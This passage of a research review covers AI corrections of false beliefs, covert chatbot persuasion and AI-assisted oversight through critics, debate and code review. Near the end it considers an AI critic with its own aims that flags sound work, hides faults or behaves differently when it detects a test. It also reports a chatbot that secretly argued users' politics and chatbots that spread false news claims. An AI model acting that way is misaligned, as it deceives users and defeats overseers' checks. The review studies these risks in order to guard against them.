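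A company could run the same analysis on its own logs but, like Biswas and Lin, could study only answers that received a reply. A user who stops replying because the correction convinced them leaves the same record as one who stops because they decided the AI is useless. The logs also don't show whether a user opened a link or looked the matter up elsewhere. The company would learn more by asking a random sample of users about the claim a week later than by reading their next message, provided that it also asks similar users who received no correction.

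### Fact-checks in public

People increasingly ask AI to correct other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that users now summon AI into public political debates online. But after Charlie Kirk was killed, social media users who turned to chatbots for news received contradictory or inaccurate answers, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). A day after the shooting, the chatbot Perplexity's X account was among those posting falsehoods. One false claim, judging by the headline of NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'*, was that Kirk was still alive.

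The same error occurred in the Kirk experiment. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered, presumably because its training had ended before the shooting. Only seven of these were with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results. Anyone who had seen the news would catch that mistake, but a confident mistake about the gunman's motives would be much harder to catch. An AI that comments on breaking news therefore needs access to current reports and should say when the facts aren't yet known.

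A correction could also be less effective in public than in a private dialogue. The person who summons the chatbot is often an opponent of the person it corrects, and an audience is watching, which adds to the face threat described in the first section. In private dialogues, neither Costello and colleagues nor Rabb and colleagues found a reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how far the AI moved them. That finding may not hold when a political opponent requests the correction in public.

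To test public corrections, such as AI-written notes under posts, a platform could show each note to a random half of the people who see the post. It could then compare whether the two halves believe and share the claim, separately for each party and for the person who wrote the post. Some notes will turn out to be wrong, and the platform should analyse those separately. Counting "helpful" ratings would not distinguish people who learned something from people who enjoyed seeing the other side corrected.

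### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

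Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, this amounted to a shift of 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

It is tempting to conclude that open persuasion works about ten times as well as covert persuasion, but the two treatments differed in several other ways:

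- **How much argument people received.** Everyone assigned to the open conversation was meant to hear the case. In the covert group, someone who used the chatbot for recipes might never have raised the policy at all.
- **How closely they attended to it.** The open conversation was about persuading them on one subject. The covert arguments arrived while people were trying to do something else.
- **When they heard it.** The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument in the first week.
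- **What they thought the researchers wanted.** An openly persuasive conversation gives people a better idea of the hoped-for answer.

The first difference alone could explain the whole gap. Suppose covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation for anyone who received a similar amount of them. The covert chatbot would then produce the average the researchers found if only 5% to 9% of its users had received that amount. The experiment therefore shows that delivering arguments this way had little effect, and leaves open how persuasive covert arguments are when people encounter them.

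Adding a fourth group, whose chatbot disagreed openly but only when the user raised the policy, could separate these explanations. This would also most closely match how a general-purpose chatbot ought to correct people, since it can't choose the subject and shouldn't hide what it is doing. However, the policy was a matter of opinion, and a user who asks a chatbot whether the Moon landings were faked has already raised the belief that needs correcting.

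### Counting the people who never start

Political scientists distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take both steps into account when they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. For a debunking chatbot, the basic calculation is

$$\text{average effect on everyone offered it} = \text{share who take part} \times \text{average effect on those who do}$$

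Paid experiments measure how much belief changes among people who talk to an AI, and nearly everyone invited agrees to talk. Outside these experiments, the number who agree can be very small. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. If the same proportion of believers agreed to discuss an antisemitic theory, and each one's belief fell by 13.1 points, average belief among everyone invited would fall by about 0.1 points.

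Even that may be optimistic, because the people who accept are unlikely to be typical. Someone who already has doubts has more reason to open a debunking chatbot than someone who has none. Even though they were being paid, 32 people, or roughly 8%, left the debunking conversation about the Trump shooting, while only three left the conversation about pets.

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, similarly argues that in politics, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it to visible effect. The lack of visible effects is some evidence against very large ones, though a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect without an experiment.

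A tool that few people use can still be worthwhile if each conversation costs little. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A health agency could calculate the cost of a correction in the same way, by dividing its total spending on advertising and running the chatbot by the number of people who still hold the more accurate view months later.

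Rabb and colleagues suggest putting debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, having trusted people recommend them, or advertising them. They also warn that people who believe a conspiracy theory may see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy. Suspicion can also reduce the effect on people who do talk to an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that an AI's corrections were less persuasive to people who had read that it was politically biased.

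Whichever route a deployer chooses, it should randomise who is invited and follow up everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. If it instead compared people who used the chatbot with people who didn't, it would mistake existing differences between them for effects of the chatbot.

### Populations and languages still to test

The experiments on antisemitic theories, election fraud and the two shootings all recruited American adults. Biswas and Lin studied only conversations in English. Deployers elsewhere have some evidence, but most of it concerns political opinions. The largest British study had more than 42,000 participants. Smithsonian magazine reports that chatbots shifted voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points, more than in the United States.

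These results make it likely that AI can change minds in many countries. They are weaker evidence that it can correct false beliefs there, because the corrections in the debunking experiments depended on the AI having detailed facts about each theory. A model's training data includes a great deal in English about the Apollo flag, but may include almost nothing about a rumour spreading in Amharic in one region of Ethiopia. The model would then lack the relevant facts, like an AI asked about the Trump shooting a few days afterwards. It could still urge caution, but the results for breaking news suggest this would have a smaller effect.

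An AI system may make more mistakes in a language such as Amharic. A professional fact-checker found almost no errors in the first debunking experiments, but those conversations were in English and about well-known theories. Before offering corrections in Amharic, a company should have fluent speakers check a sample of them, then run a trial in that language that includes both true and false beliefs.

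Even within the United States, online panels leave out teenagers, people who can't comfortably read several hundred words at a time, and people who distrust universities too much to join a study. These groups may respond differently. A company could recruit teenagers through schools and try a spoken version for people who struggle with long text. People who refuse to take part in research are harder to study, and a randomised invitation in a product they already use may be the only practical way to include them.

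## Using AI corrections to help people supervise AI systems

So far, most of the people receiving corrections have been members of the public. People who check an AI system's work sometimes need correcting too, for example when they approve a program with a security hole or mark a chatbot's false answer as true. In AI-assisted oversight, people supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems, and much of that help is correction.

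### Why supervisors need help

There is often more work than people can check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

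People also miss faults when they have time. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test at a machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, 475 people checked whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Their verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time.

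If raters mistakenly approve answers that merely look good, training the AI on their ratings will produce more such answers.

### Critics, debates and assisted rating

The reviewer gives an AI critic a piece of work and the instructions for it, and the critic returns comments on particular lines or claims. The reviewer checks each comment, accepts or dismisses it, and then decides whether to approve the work. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic for code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can read the rest of a program and run it, while most earlier tools were given little more than the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped a model catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms.

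In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that a false claim is hard to defend against an opponent able to expose it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time and saw only the previous rounds, so neither had the last word.

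Researchers proposed debate in 2018, and the first human experiments, in 2022, found no benefit. Carro and colleagues write that debate helped in 2023, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that many of the favourable results come from cases where the debaters could quote decisive evidence that the judge lacked.

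Assisted rating divides the work between a person and an AI. Jain and colleagues built an AI that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply, and rates the sentence as accurate or not. The AI does this 50 times and takes the most common rating. Its confidence is the share of valid attempts that gave that rating. If its confidence is above 62%, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise a person rates the sentence, with or without some of the AI's notes on the screen.

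### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested assisted rating on 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already checked:

| Who rated the sentences | Right |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The AI, with people who saw its evidence rating those sentences | 91.3% |

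People improved on the AI because the two made mistakes on different sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Choosing the 62% cut-off on the same data probably inflates the result a little.

The AI's notes on those 280 sentences came from a system that did worse on them than people did, so they could easily have done harm. To find out which parts helped, the researchers gave different groups different parts of the notes:

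| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning, rating and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two full sets of notes arguing opposite ratings | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's conclusions made people agree with it more whether it was right or wrong, as the explanations did in earlier experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. The opposing notes may have failed because they were twice as long as any other version and people stopped reading.

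As the same pool of raters got more practice, the accuracy of individual unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the full notes with the AI's rating and confidence made people less accurate than no notes. Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from evidence, because many of the people who produced the 91.3% figure had already done the task. With practised raters, the combination of AI and people reached 90.3%.

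### Debate compared with a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, and that side was wrong about half the time.

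Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the adviser correctly contradicted a judge, the judge accepted the correction in 74.7% of sessions. But when it contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer in 50.7% of sessions.

Published figures for judges with mainstream views show that debate led them to fix about 43% of their wrong answers and abandon about 13% of their right ones. A single adviser that contradicted them led them to fix 77.5% and abandon 60.5%. Their *d'*, which measures how well they discriminated between their wrong and right answers, was about 0.94 with debate and 0.49 with the adviser. So judges changed their minds less often after a debate, but were better at judging when they should.

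However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. The same figures imply that judges would have been right about 84% of the time with an adviser that was always right and 38% with one that was always wrong. If judges responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. Debate therefore makes most sense when a supervisor has no good reason to think the AI is right that often.

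Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 507 people, most of whom judged a claim about an unfamiliar technology after reading a debate. One question was whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the final gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that people learned something from the debates, but weaker evidence that they learned more than they would have from a single adviser.

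Pooling the votes of small groups of judges, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Judges who were at least 75% sure after reading were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, so a supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

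Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Without added instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though Claude's drop could be due to chance.

### AI feedback to peer reviewers

Reviewing scientific papers is much like supervising an AI, because reviewers look for faults in long technical work they didn't write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI read about half of the 44,831 reviews and privately sent the reviewer suggestions, usually three or four, which the reviewer could ignore.

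Reviewers changed 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received AI suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because the AI sent no suggestions for 3,521 of the reports selected to receive them, mostly ones it rated as already good. Including those, reviewers changed at least 22.4% of the selected reports, so the suggestions prompted revisions in at least 13 of every 100.

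The AI looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Most of its 69,836 suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific, for instance by naming a missing analysis or explaining what was wrong with a method. Reviewers took up 17.7% of all suggestions. The rate ranged from 14% to 18% across five kinds of suggestion, such as comments on figures and comments on proofs, and the differences were not significant. Among reviewers who revised their reports, those who had received fewer suggestions took up a larger share of them.

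Few suggestions told a reviewer that they were mistaken, because the AI could do so only if it quoted the passage that proved it. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. In this case the AI corrected a mistake, but the trial mainly shows how often experts clarify their reviews when asked, which takes effort but doesn't require admitting an error.

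Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised report in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came from reviewers who had accepted most of the suggestions they received, so this is weak evidence about a typical report. No one recorded which suggestions were right, so we can't tell whether reviewers accepted the good ones and ignored the bad ones. With feedback, 32.3% of papers were accepted, compared with 30.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

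A trial at another conference, ICML 2026, tested rules about reviewers' own use of AI. One group of reviewers could not use language models at all, while the other could use them to understand papers and polish reviews but not to judge papers. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of rule had almost no effect on which papers were accepted or what scores they received. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it forbade, so a rule alone is not enough to ensure that reviews rely on human judgment.

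AI may be better at suggesting what to look at than at deciding. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) tested two models and found them potentially useful for drafting comments under human oversight but unsuitable for scoring or screening papers. It recommends telling the model to verify what it reads, which takes little effort and should be the default.

### What programmers do with an AI's comments

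Programmers now receive AI corrections in enormous numbers, usually as comments on a proposed change. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 such comments on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared AI reviewers with human ones across 278,790 conversations on the same site. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers. Together with OpenAI's own records, these give very different rates of acceptance:

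| Source | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | A reviewer kept the AI's point in the final review | 89% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 55% to 73%, depending on the AI |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after a comment | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the AI's suggested code | 16.6% (56.5% for human suggestions) |

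Much of the spread probably comes from different definitions of an accepted suggestion. Someone can click "resolved" in a second without changing the code, while Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if it survived into the finished program. The tools and projects differed too. The gap in acceptance rates between AI and human suggestions also doesn't measure prejudice against AI, since people may have made better suggestions.

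Programmers' replies are more informative than these rates. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112, the programmer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67, the programmer said the AI was wrong. In another 114, the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. But about 93% of 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply, so a company that wants to know why its staff dismiss corrections has to ask them.

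The same study found that programmers were most likely to accept a comment if it included replacement code they could apply directly, and less likely if it was long and complex. The comments they accepted more often may have been better or only easier to act on, and replacement code that can be applied directly makes a wrong correction easier to accept too.

#### Looking only where the AI points

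Tufano and colleagues planted faults in small programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that the researchers had secretly written to list every planted fault.

Developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. With ChatGPT's review, they reported more minor faults than developers working alone, but did not report a larger number of serious ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. An AI reviewer can therefore increase the number of faults people report while narrowing where they look, and a count of reported faults would not show this narrowing.

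### How the form of the task affects checking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check an AI's answers when they can see the evidence. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, with a reading of each table presented as an AI's, such as a firm's emissions for 2020. People marked each reading as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the readings themselves to control the errors.

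People are less likely to choose an answer when it requires extra work. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a reading as incorrect. They marked fewer readings as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer good readings. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors.

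People who disliked AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong readings, though they also rejected more correct ones. Their suspicion helped because four of the seven scored readings were wrong. Their needless rejections would matter much more with an AI that was right 95% of the time, so this result doesn't show that people who dislike AI are generally better at supervising it.

Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three wrong readings in a row made a difference, but the kind of error mattered a lot. People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Supervisors most need a critic's help with this last kind of error, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether the critic is right.

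### A more persuasive critic

Suppose a reviewer has approved 950 outputs from an AI system, of which 50 are flawed and 900 are sound. An AI critic then reads them all and flags 40 of the flawed outputs and 90 of the sound ones. The reviewer accepts 75% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, and so catches 30 flaws and rejects 18 sound outputs.

The company now makes the critic more persuasive, perhaps by having it write more fluently and sound more certain. The reviewer then accepts 90% of the right flags and 60% of the wrong ones, catching 36 flaws and rejecting 54 sound outputs. The reviewer catches 6 more flaws than before but also rejects 36 more sound outputs.

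| Critic | Flags accepted | Flaws caught | Sound outputs rejected | Flawed share of rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 of 130 | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| More persuasive | 90 of 130 | 36 | 54 | 40% |
| Original, with half as many false flags | 39 of 85 | 30 | 9 | 77% |

With the more persuasive critic, the reviewer is worse at telling right flags from wrong ones, with *d'* falling from about 1.52 to 1.03. A company that tracked acceptance would think the critic had improved, because acceptance rises from 37% to 69%. The more persuasive critic is worth having only if missing a flaw is more than six times as bad as rejecting a sound output (36 divided by 6). That may be true of a flaw that could leak patients' records, but not of a clumsy sentence in a summary.

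The last row shows another way to spend the company's effort. If the critic raised half as many false flags and the reviewer went on accepting flags at the same rates, the reviewer would catch the same 30 flaws, reject 9 fewer sound outputs and have 45 fewer flags to read. Trębacz and colleagues made a similar choice at OpenAI, accepting that their critic would miss some faults so that programmers would keep reading its comments. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

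$$P(\text{right}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

In the example, 40 of the 130 flags are right, or 31%. If catching a flaw saves an hour, checking a flag takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10, the average flag is worth about 6.5 minutes. If catching a flaw saves only half an hour, the average flag loses nearly 3 minutes, and the company should keep only the flags most likely to be right. (The formula assumes that people act on every right flag. If they accept three quarters of them, the saving shrinks by a quarter.)

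### What carries over from conspiracy believers

Someone reviewing code or rating answers has the work on the screen, is paid to find faults, and has less of their identity at stake than someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings. They may also receive fifty corrections in a day, while most people in the debunking experiments argued about one belief in one sitting. Those experiments therefore can't show how people respond to dozens of corrections a day.

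The finding about evidence is the most likely to apply to supervising AI systems. Believers hardly changed their minds when the AI gave no facts or reasons, and Google DeepMind's raters did best when shown quotations without a verdict. But those raters came from an online panel, and the quotations stopped helping as the raters gained experience. Specialists may need a different kind of evidence, such as a test that makes a program fail, but these studies include no direct comparison.

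None of these experiments tested what happens when trained reviewers learn what an AI critic has been told to do. Telling people that a campaign's chatbot was instructed to persuade them halved its effect on their opinions, but a notice like this made less difference for conspiracy beliefs. Reviewers already expect a critic to look for faults, so a notice may change little. It should matter, though, if the instructions make the critic's flags uninformative. For example, a critic told to find five faults in every output will list five even when the output is perfect, so a reviewer who knows this should ignore the number of flags and judge each one only on its evidence.

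Researchers have only partly tested whether showing an AI's confidence helps raters. Seeing the AI's rating with its confidence led raters to follow it when it was wrong, even though the confidence figures were fairly well calibrated. Experienced specialists may or may not use such figures better. They might instead reject correct advice, like the dermatologists who rejected most valid corrections. Researchers have not yet tested whether a warm tone, or a label attributing the comment to a colleague, changes how well trained reviewers tell right flags from wrong ones.

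### When the critic is mistaken or has aims of its own

Reviewers can check a critic's false flags because they appear on the screen, but nothing shows them the flaws the critic missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no flags as a guarantee of safety.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) describes systematic overcorrection, in which models that judge whether code meets its requirements flag correct code as wrong. It also examines biases that arise when the prompt asks for explanations and fixes. Developers who want a critic to explain its objections should therefore check whether asking for explanations produces more false flags.

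An AI critic may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The reviewer's comments led to changes 46% of the time on code written entirely by the AI and 53% of the time on code written by people. Differences in the code, the comments or the people reading them could explain the gap. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code, but say there is no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to avoid its own checks. A second critic from another developer is useful if it catches flaws that the first one misses, and a company can test whether it does.

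An AI critic with its own aims could flag good work to get people to reject it, or leave out faults so that people miss them. As with the suspected agenda in the first section, making the critic more accurate wouldn't fix this. Reviewers can catch bad flags by checking the evidence, but they need a separate search to find faults the critic left out.

That search takes a lot of work when flaws are rare. In the worked example, the critic left 820 outputs unflagged, 10 of them flawed. An expert who checked 100 of the 820 at random would have roughly a one in four chance of finding no flaws, and would need to check about 210 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known flaws is quicker. If the critic flags 80 of 100 planted flaws, it probably catches between 71% and 87% of flaws like those. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, though, and the critic might treat them differently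 if it detects that they are a test, so the company needs some random checks as well.

### A review procedure

The following order puts these findings together. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. Collect outputs whose flaws experts already know, and add some planted ones. Measure how well reviewers do alone, how well the critic does alone, and how well they do together. If the combination is worse than the critic alone, let people review only the outputs on which they do better, as Jain and colleagues did.
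2. Have the reviewer examine the output and record a verdict and a confidence rating before the critic's comments appear. This also preserves faults that the reviewer would find without help.
3. Show the flags, most serious first, each with the line, quotation or failed test that supports it. Leave out the critic's overall verdict and confidence. Let the critic report that it found nothing.
4. Ask the reviewer to accept or dismiss each flag and choose a reason from a short list. Ask for a reason either way, because asking only for reasons to dismiss a flag would make accepting it the easy option.
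5. Have the reviewer spend a few minutes on the parts of the work that the critic did not mention.
6. If the reviewer and the critic still disagree about something serious, get separate verdicts from two more people and take the majority. If the decisive evidence lies in material too long for them to read, try a debate in which each side must quote it.
7. Have experts check a random sample of accepted flags, dismissed flags and unflagged outputs, without seeing what the reviewer decided.
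8. Repeat the first step whenever the critic or the AI under review changes, and every few months in any case, since practised reviewers may no longer need the same help.

The company can then log the following figures, shown here with their values for the original critic in the worked example:

| Figure to log | Example | What to do if it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed outputs that the critic flags | 80% | Improve the critic or add a second one |
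| Share of flags that are right | 31% | Have the critic hold back its weakest flags |
| Share of right flags that reviewers accept | 75% | Show clearer evidence, or reduce the number of flags |
| Share of wrong flags that reviewers accept | 20% | Remove verdicts and persuasive wording, and check whether reviewers have enough time |
| Flaws that reviewers find outside the flags | Not given | Check whether reviewers have stopped looking for themselves |
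| Minutes spent on each flag | Not given | If reviewers are rushing, reduce their workload |
| Flaws remaining in approved outputs | 20 of 902 | Find out whether the critic missed them or the reviewer dismissed the flag |

The company should log these figures separately for serious and minor flaws, because a critic that catches every spelling mistake but no security holes could still score 80% on the first line.
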